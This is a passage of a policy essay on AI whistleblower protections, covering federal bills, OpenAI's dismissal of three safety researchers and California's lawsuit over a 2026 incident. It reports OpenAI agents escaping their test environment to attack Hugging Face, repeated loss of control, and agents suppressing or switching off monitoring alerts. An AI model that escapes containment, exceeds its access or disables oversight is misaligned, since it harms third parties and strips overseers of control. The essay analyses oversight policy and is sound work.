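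By this test, the danger in Case B is extremely serious and could materialise soon, because the model is already available. The case is weaker on likelihood, because the evaluator cannot estimate how probable an attack is. Test results showing that the safeguards often fail would help, as would a second expert who agreed. The type of weapon would not matter, although it does under SB 53.

The bill would also help someone who foresaw an accident. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who warned the government before the company's agent escaped from its tests and reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected the employee. The bill probably would have, if the employee reasonably believed that OpenAI was not doing enough to prevent the escape.

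### Eighteen months in Congress

In June 2025, 22 organisations endorsed the bill in a letter to Senator Bill Cassidy, whose committee handles it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Bullock and Arnold thought at the time that it was as likely to pass as any AI measure, because both parties supported it and the industry had not pushed back much.

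But support did not lead to a vote. PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, listed no activity after the bill was referred to Cassidy's committee, and the National Whistleblower Center was still collecting signatures for it in the autumn of 2026. The bill does not appear to have left the committee by early December. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

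Grassley and Coons tried a faster route in June 2026, proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the 2027 defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote because Congress passes a defence bill every year. However, senators file hundreds of amendments to it each year, and most never get a vote. Sayidali and colleagues also say the amendment adds contractors, but the original bill already covers independent contractors. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed the final bill, and Grassley and Coons had not announced that it would include their protections.

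The Great American AI Act is a much broader proposal that includes whistleblower protections. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Sayidali and colleagues find that it shares the main strengths of Grassley's bill, including the reasonable-belief standard, protection for internal and external reports, and a ban on forced arbitration. They praise it, but with more reservations than they have about the other two.

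The rest of the draft could matter more to insiders than its whistleblower section. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed independent auditor to review them every six months. The auditor could see unredacted records and talk to staff. It would assess whether the company follows its safety framework and whether its safeguards reduce catastrophic risks enough. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the auditor would have seven days to tell the federal government.

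Such an auditor might find the skipped tests in Case A without any whistleblower. In Case B, the auditor would have to judge whether the safeguards were adequate, which no California official has a duty to do. The evaluator's warning would then reach someone with the access and duty to check it. But the company would choose and presumably pay the auditor, so the draft relies on licensing rules about conflicts of interest to keep the auditor independent.

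The draft would also restrict state AI laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If that suspended SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, the skipped tests would no longer violate California law. A new federal duty could replace SB 53's, and Grassley's bill would then cover reports of a breach. If Congress passed the restriction without an equivalent federal duty, the evaluator in Case A would be worse off than today.

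*House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that many observers expected the draft to fail because of opposition from industry and members of Congress. On 23 July the draft's sponsors introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as drawn from the larger draft. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists independent audits, incident reporting and risk-management frameworks among the bill's requirements, but not whistleblower protection.

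Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that, after the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a committee session on the FRONTIER Act in September and for new language on containing AI systems. Congress had not enacted the bill by early December.

### Amendments for AI companies in particular

AIWI supports Grassley's bill and wants Congress to strengthen it. Several of the changes that Gitau and colleagues propose respond to features of the AI industry, including how it pays employees. They would add equity to the definition of back pay. Sayidali and colleagues would also explicitly define taking back someone's equity as retaliation. Both changes would take only a sentence or so, and they would settle whether the bill covers equity, a question that affects senior employees most.

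Outside evaluators are harder to protect. Researchers at an independent testing organisation may have no contract with the AI company, and the company may not pay their employer either. If such a researcher reported that the company had published only the favourable results, the company could cut off access to its models, and the bill would give the researcher no clear claim. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or safety information.

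The early history of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act suggests that this kind of gap can leave many whistleblowers unprotected. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Act, many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary rather than the listed company. Grassley, who had helped write the provision, protested, and Congress extended it to subsidiaries in 2010.

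The AIWI amendment would still leave out researchers who test public models without any agreement. A company also needs to be able to withdraw access from a tester who misuses it. The bill's burden of proof could distinguish this from retaliation, because a company with evidence of misuse could show that it would have withdrawn access even without the tester's report.

The bill would make a silencing contract unenforceable against a whistleblower, but a company could still ask employees to sign one. A March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that employees who don't know the contract is unenforceable may stay silent. Gitau and colleagues would therefore ban such contracts, as the SEC's Rule 21F-17 does for reports about securities violations. This is probably the most useful of their proposed changes, because it would help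 employees who never consult a lawyer.

Withdrawing an employee's visa sponsorship in response to a report would count as retaliation. An employee who credibly showed that this had put their immigration status at risk could get permission to work and protection from removal without first winning the case. Both would last up to two years and be renewable while the complaint was pending. Some people about to lose their status for other reasons might file weak complaints to get this protection, which is presumably why the proposal requires documentary evidence.

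Gitau and colleagues also want fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation. A company with revenue of $20 billion could pay $200 million for retaliating against one person, compared with SB 53's maximum of $10,000. They would add prison terms of up to five years for people who deliberately retaliate against someone for disclosing a serious danger. These penalties would get executives' attention but also give companies a strong reason to oppose a bill that few have openly opposed so far.

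### Should the law protect disclosure to the press?

AIWI's most far-reaching amendment would protect an employee's public disclosure in any of three situations: the employee has already reported internally or externally without adequate action in a reasonable time; the employee reasonably believes the danger is imminent and serious; or the employee reasonably believes an official report would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. The amendment would still not protect disclosure of classified information.

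These conditions resemble Article 15 of the EU directive but are looser. In the EU, waiting for a response counts only if the insider has told an authority. Under AIWI's wording, someone could tell a manager, wait a reasonable time and then call a newspaper without contacting the government. The futility condition could be looser still. Every respondent whose views Koch described in 2025 doubted that the government would understand a report or act on it. If a court accepted that general doubt as reasonable, the exception would cover almost everyone.

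Gitau and colleagues argue that without such protection, employees must either stay in official channels that have failed or lose everything by going public. They also present public disclosure as an alternative to regulation, because companies could develop models freely if insiders could alert the public when something went wrong. MacLean's case supports part of this argument. He first tried a supervisor and the inspector general, and publicity then solved the problem within a day. If he had waited for an agency to formally fail to act, the flights would have left without marshals.

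The usual objection to protecting disclosures to journalists is that publishing a trade secret reveals it to competitors and destroys its value, which doesn't happen when a regulator reads it. This is a good reason to limit what an employee may reveal, but a weaker reason to deny all protection. Many important disclosures contain no useful technology and would help competitors little, such as the fact that a company skipped a test.

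AIWI's amendment does not adequately address the national security risks of disclosures about AI. Its exclusion of classified information would cover government secrets, but instructions for bypassing a model's safeguards may be dangerous without being classified. MacLean's disclosure carried a similar risk, since it could have told hijackers which flights had no marshals. The EU directive limits this risk by protecting only information that the person reasonably believed was necessary to reveal the breach. Adding the same limit to AIWI's proposed conditions would improve them considerably.

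If a claim is wrong, a regulator can investigate it in private and close the case, whereas a public accusation may damage the company before anyone has checked it. The harm is greater for a listed company, whose share price can fall within minutes. A journalist may catch the error, as reporters normally ask the company for comment and look for a second source. But AIWI's wording protects disclosure to the public in general, so it would also cover someone who posted the claim on social media without asking anyone. The reasonable-belief requirement would exclude invented claims, but not an honest mistake by someone who had seen only part of the evidence.

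A narrower rule could answer much of this criticism. It would protect disclosure to the press only if an authority had received a report and missed a fixed deadline, or if waiting would probably allow serious harm. In either case, it would cover only the information needed to explain the danger. The evaluator in Case B might qualify, but the one in Case A would usually have to wait. The rule would also give agencies a reason to answer reports on time.

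The politics are less favourable. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch advise against asking American legislators to protect public disclosures, even though both co-wrote the AIWI analysis that asks for this protection. Their caution is understandable, because a bill that covers only confidential reports has already gone eighteen months without a vote.

### Going through Congress

Members of Congress can make a problem public even if the law does not protect insiders who call a reporter. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the 2024 open letter, testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2024. He said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Reporters could quote his testimony without Saunders having leaked anything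 to them.

He testified about the kind of security lapse that Grassley's bill covers separately from other dangers. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican at the time, co-sponsored the bill eight months later. The testimony may have influenced the bill's wording, though many people in Washington were already worried about the theft of AI models.

Congress has an advantage over most regulators in Case B. A regulator usually needs a possible violation before it can act, but a committee can investigate a danger that breaks no law to decide whether to change the law. It can call witnesses and subpoena documents. The Constitution also protects members from lawsuits over what they say in official proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record, and the Supreme Court later held that prosecutors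 could not question him about it.

That protection covers the senator but not the source. Saunders had already left OpenAI when he testified, so the company could not fire him. A current employee who gave the same testimony would have federal whistleblower protection only if an existing law, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, covered the subject. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets might not help either, because it requires the disclosure to be made in confidence and the hearing is public. Grassley's bill would protect the employee from retaliation for giving information to any member or committee of Congress, and for testifying in a congressional investigation.

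An insider who chooses Congress still has to trust the people who receive the information. The bill does not prohibit a member's office from giving a report to a newspaper, as Grassley's office did with the OpenAI complaint, or from revealing who sent it. Congress also cannot fine a company or delay a model without passing a law. When Meta missed Hawley's deadline for documents about its chatbot rules, he could threaten a subpoena but could not order the company to change the chatbots. A sympathetic senator may therefore help an insider in much the same way as a newspaper, by putting public pressure on the company, but the insider would have better legal protection if the bill passes.

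## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers and California's lawsuit

Two events involving OpenAI tested existing protections. Around 1 October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public. The dismissals raise the question of whether an employee can safely talk to an outside evaluator, and the lawsuit gives some idea of how the state will respond to a dangerous AI experiment.

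### The Hugging Face incident and its investigators

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They seem to have been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and they reached five customer datasets.

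OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit evaluator, to investigate independently. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had six days of access, and that critics thought OpenAI had given METR too little time and information. METR published a detailed report in late August.

An outside investigator can learn about a company's systems only from the records it receives and the staff who talk to it. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for METR; Mikita Balesni, who also worked on its investigation of the incident; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

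### OpenAI's account

The *Wall Street Journal* broke the story on 1 October. The three researchers say they did not give the news to the media, so the newspaper probably heard it from someone else.

OpenAI said that day that an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct. The *Journal* reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Bloomberg, at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

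On 9 October OpenAI added that the three had broken "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It has not said publicly which policies they broke or what information they shared. Forlini (2026) noted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI also did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

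OpenAI may have respectable reasons for saying so little. Employers rarely discuss personnel files in public, and a detailed explanation might reveal the information that OpenAI wanted to protect. A company that has just had a serious security failure also has good reason to be strict about who describes its infrastructure to outsiders.

### The researchers' letter

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which they sent to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies and posted on social media. They explained each dismissal separately.

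Korbak says the company told him orally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent, OpenAI was still developing its policies during the work, and he made every effort to follow the policies in place at the time.

Balesni was working on a commitment between AI companies to keep their models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can read this text for signs that a model is cheating or planning something harmful. Some new designs would make this monitoring harder. According to the letter, Balesni coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was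 "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

Wang says OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't, and the executive's messages stayed mixed with her own. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Her explanation does not involve evaluators.

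The three also deny leaking to The Information, which published an article on 1 September about concerns over monitoring OpenAI's new Astra model. They say they do not know who did, and that the article damaged their work on limiting designs that nobody can monitor. They had also heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but say the company never raised it with them.

Most of the letter is about the researchers' colleagues who remained at OpenAI. The researchers asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

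### What is in dispute

OpenAI and the researchers disagree about whether anyone broke a rule, how clear the rules were, and why the company dismissed them. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the letter describes policies that OpenAI was still writing. OpenAI denies that safety concerns played a part, while Balesni believes the company dismissed all three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

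Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the policies and the findings of the investigation. The reasons the researchers report come from conversations with the company, and OpenAI has not publicly confirmed them. OpenAI may also have dismissed each person for a different reason. Korbak could have followed the rules as he understood them and still told METR more than his managers wanted. Wang's account, if correct, describes a mistake and an IT failure, and many employers would not dismiss someone for that alone. But OpenAI says there was a pattern of misconduct, and she may not know everything the company considered.

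The timing of the dismissals made OpenAI look inconsistent. On 12 September, Sam Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. About two weeks later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that commits companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The dismissals came two days after that, according to the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), which criticizes OpenAI for promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissing people for doing so. The criticism is fair if Korbak's account is right, but a company can sincerely want to help evaluators and still want to control who tells them what.

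Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may become more cautious. Wang wrote that the message to them was to avoid raising concerns or working closely with outside groups, because "you could be next, without being told why". An OpenAI employee who reads both accounts still cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe. Nobody has publicly identified The Information's source, while Korbak, whose job included contact with METR, was dismissed. To employees, an anonymous leak could therefore look safer than talking openly with an evaluator the company had invited in.

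The publicity brought political support. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said on X that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers". *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by the end of October, twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI and to keep the company's pause on a model in place until independent oversight existed. They belonged to the minority party in a House that had not passed any of the proposed federal protections, so they could not require an answer.

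### Does the law protect talking to an evaluator?

As of early December 2026, none of the three appears to have sued OpenAI or invoked a whistleblower law. In their letter, they cite no statute and do not ask for their jobs back or for compensation. They would generally still have until about October 2027 to complain to California's Labor Commissioner.

The researchers' main defence, that they were doing authorised work, would not help them much in court, because employers can fire at-will employees who have broken no rule. The researchers would need to have made a protected disclosure.

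SB 53 is very unlikely to protect a conversation with METR, because METR is not among the recipients the law covers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote, in a post that Nolan quotes, that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations. He added that a lawful dismissal can still be wrong, and that he did not yet know what the three researchers had shared.

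METR's staff would probably not qualify as internal recipients under California law, because they were not OpenAI employees and had no authority over Korbak. A lawyer might argue that METR was effectively part of OpenAI's internal investigation. That argument would be stronger if OpenAI had formally appointed METR to receive employees' concerns, for instance by having it run the internal hotline.

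The researchers' conversations inside OpenAI are more likely to be protected. Balesni discussed the loss of monitorability with executives and board members. If he told them that a specific new design created a catastrophic risk, and had reasonable cause to believe it, SB 53 might protect that warning. He would then have to show that the warning, and not only his contact with outsiders, contributed to his dismissal. The letter gives too little detail about these discussions to tell whether any would qualify.

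An employee in Korbak's position could also report the same facts to the Attorney General before discussing them with an evaluator. The law might protect that report, which would give the employee a legal argument, but it would not cover the later conversation with the evaluator.

Bullock thinks the law probably should not protect disclosures to outside safety groups. Deciding which groups count would be difficult, since anyone can start an organisation and call it a safety group. Such a group might also have links to a competitor, and its members, unlike the Attorney General's staff, would not answer to the public for how they used the information.

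These objections are weaker when the company has chosen the evaluator and bound it to secrecy. METR was already seeing confidential records with OpenAI's permission. A narrow rule could protect employees who give safety information to their employer's contracted evaluator, if the information falls within the scope of the contract. AIWI's proposal to protect evaluators' staff under federal law would not do this by itself, because it covers the people who receive the information and not necessarily the employee who provides it.

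### California's case against OpenAI

In September, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and his office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. The California Attorney General's Office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that the state was also monitoring whether the rest of the AI industry was complying with California law. California sued OpenAI less than seven weeks after the subpoena.

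The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without enough safeguards and monitoring. It also says the company did not follow its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control, which the state calls misleading.

On its first page, the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and reduce the danger. It also wants the company to repay money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from them, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group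 PBC.

SB 53 is not among the laws on that first page. The state could still use it, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over practices that violate other statutes. But SB 53 does not fit the attack on Hugging Face well, because its definition of a loss-of-control incident requires a death or injury. The allegation that OpenAI broke its internal policies resembles Case A, but those policies may not be part of the published framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow.

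The older laws don't have these limits, but their fines are smaller. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The total could be much higher if the court instead counted each misleading statement or misled customer as a violation. The court orders would probably matter more than the fines to a company of OpenAI's size.

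### What the state's evidence rests on

According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. These counts do not measure how serious the incidents were.

Other evidence was already public. Boone (2026) writes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI had published reports on its safety problems, including one in October about agents inside the company that could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. The state also refers to similar attacks that OpenAI and third parties identified after July. Independent researchers revealed one of the best known, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki.

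Insiders are much less visible. The complaint's introduction quotes current and former employees who warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", but they were speaking about the pace of AI development in general, not about what happened at OpenAI. Nothing published suggests that a protected disclosure prompted the investigation, though a confidential report could have helped without anyone outside the office knowing.

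California accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details of all the incidents and of answering the subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These are the state's allegations, and companies often dispute how much a subpoena requires them to hand over.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the suit seems to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the incident, publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards, and would keep working constructively with the Attorney General. His point about the industry has some support, since the EU's AI Office has also questioned Anthropic about agents that broke into other organisations' systems. But that point does not address the charge that OpenAI misled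 people about its own precautions. No court has ruled on the claims.

### Would the Attorney General act on an insider's report?

The case shows that the office is willing to sue a leading AI company and can do so quickly. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, and the state sued less than four months later. The complaint lists eight of the office's lawyers besides Bonta. This gives insiders who doubt that any official would read a technical report some reason to think one would.

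The lawsuit is weaker evidence about how the office would treat a confidential warning. By the time the office opened its investigation, a named company had already been attacked and OpenAI had admitted that its agents were responsible. A new report from an insider would usually come with none of this. If the evaluator in Case B made a report, the state would have to judge whether a disaster was likely.

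An insider who knew about the undisclosed incidents could add to the suit by telling investigators when they happened, who wrote the internal reports and where the company keeps those reports. The state could then demand particular documents, which are harder to withhold than information about incidents in general. An employee who relied on California's general whistleblower statute would also find it easier to defend their belief that OpenAI had deceived the public, because the state's attorney general has now taken the same view.

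California's lawsuit might help the evaluator in Case B. The state argues that a company can create a public nuisance by experimenting with dangerous models without proper safeguards. If a court agrees, an employee may be able to argue that releasing such a model is also unlawful, even if the company kept all its promises. The evaluator could then rely on the general statute, which does not require the danger to fit SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. But a court might limit the state's theory to experiments that have already harmed someone, or reject it.

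### Evaluators with access to the companies

Shortly after the dismissals, the two companies gave outside evaluators a more permanent role. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff members had received access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

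In mid-November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR, but it did not. Balesni had helped to found Apollo Research, one of the new assessors.

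These arrangements could reduce the need for whistleblowers. In Case A, an evaluator with access to the test records could compare them with the published framework and notice that some tests were missing, if that comparison fell within its agreed scope. In Case B, the embedded staff would have the technical knowledge to check the employee's argument that the safeguards will not hold. Few journalists could check this argument, and California has not yet shown that its officials can.

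An embedded evaluator also gives an employee some protection from being identified. If a newspaper prints the contents of a test report, the company can search for the leaker, but METR might ask about the same report because it found it in the files. An employee could suggest where to look without handing over a document, although a company with good records might still notice who had spoken to whom.

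The agreements Anthropic and OpenAI announced are between the company and the evaluator. They do not make the evaluator a protected recipient under SB 53, so an employee who talks to one depends on the company's permission. Korbak believed he had that permission. A company could also decide that a concern was outside the agreed scope or redact it from a report. The evaluator could publish criticism but could not order the company to delay a model.

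Anthropic compared METR's staff to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. But bank examiners work for the government, and federal banking law protects bank employees who report violations to them. METR is a private organisation that is there with the company's agreement, and an employee who reports a violation to it has no similar protection.

A company could close part of this gap by itself. It could promise in its employment contracts that any employee may raise a safety concern with the embedded evaluators, and forbid managers to ask who did. Employees could then try to enforce that promise in court. A legislature could add such evaluators to the list of protected recipients, which would also help employees whose company refused to make the promise.
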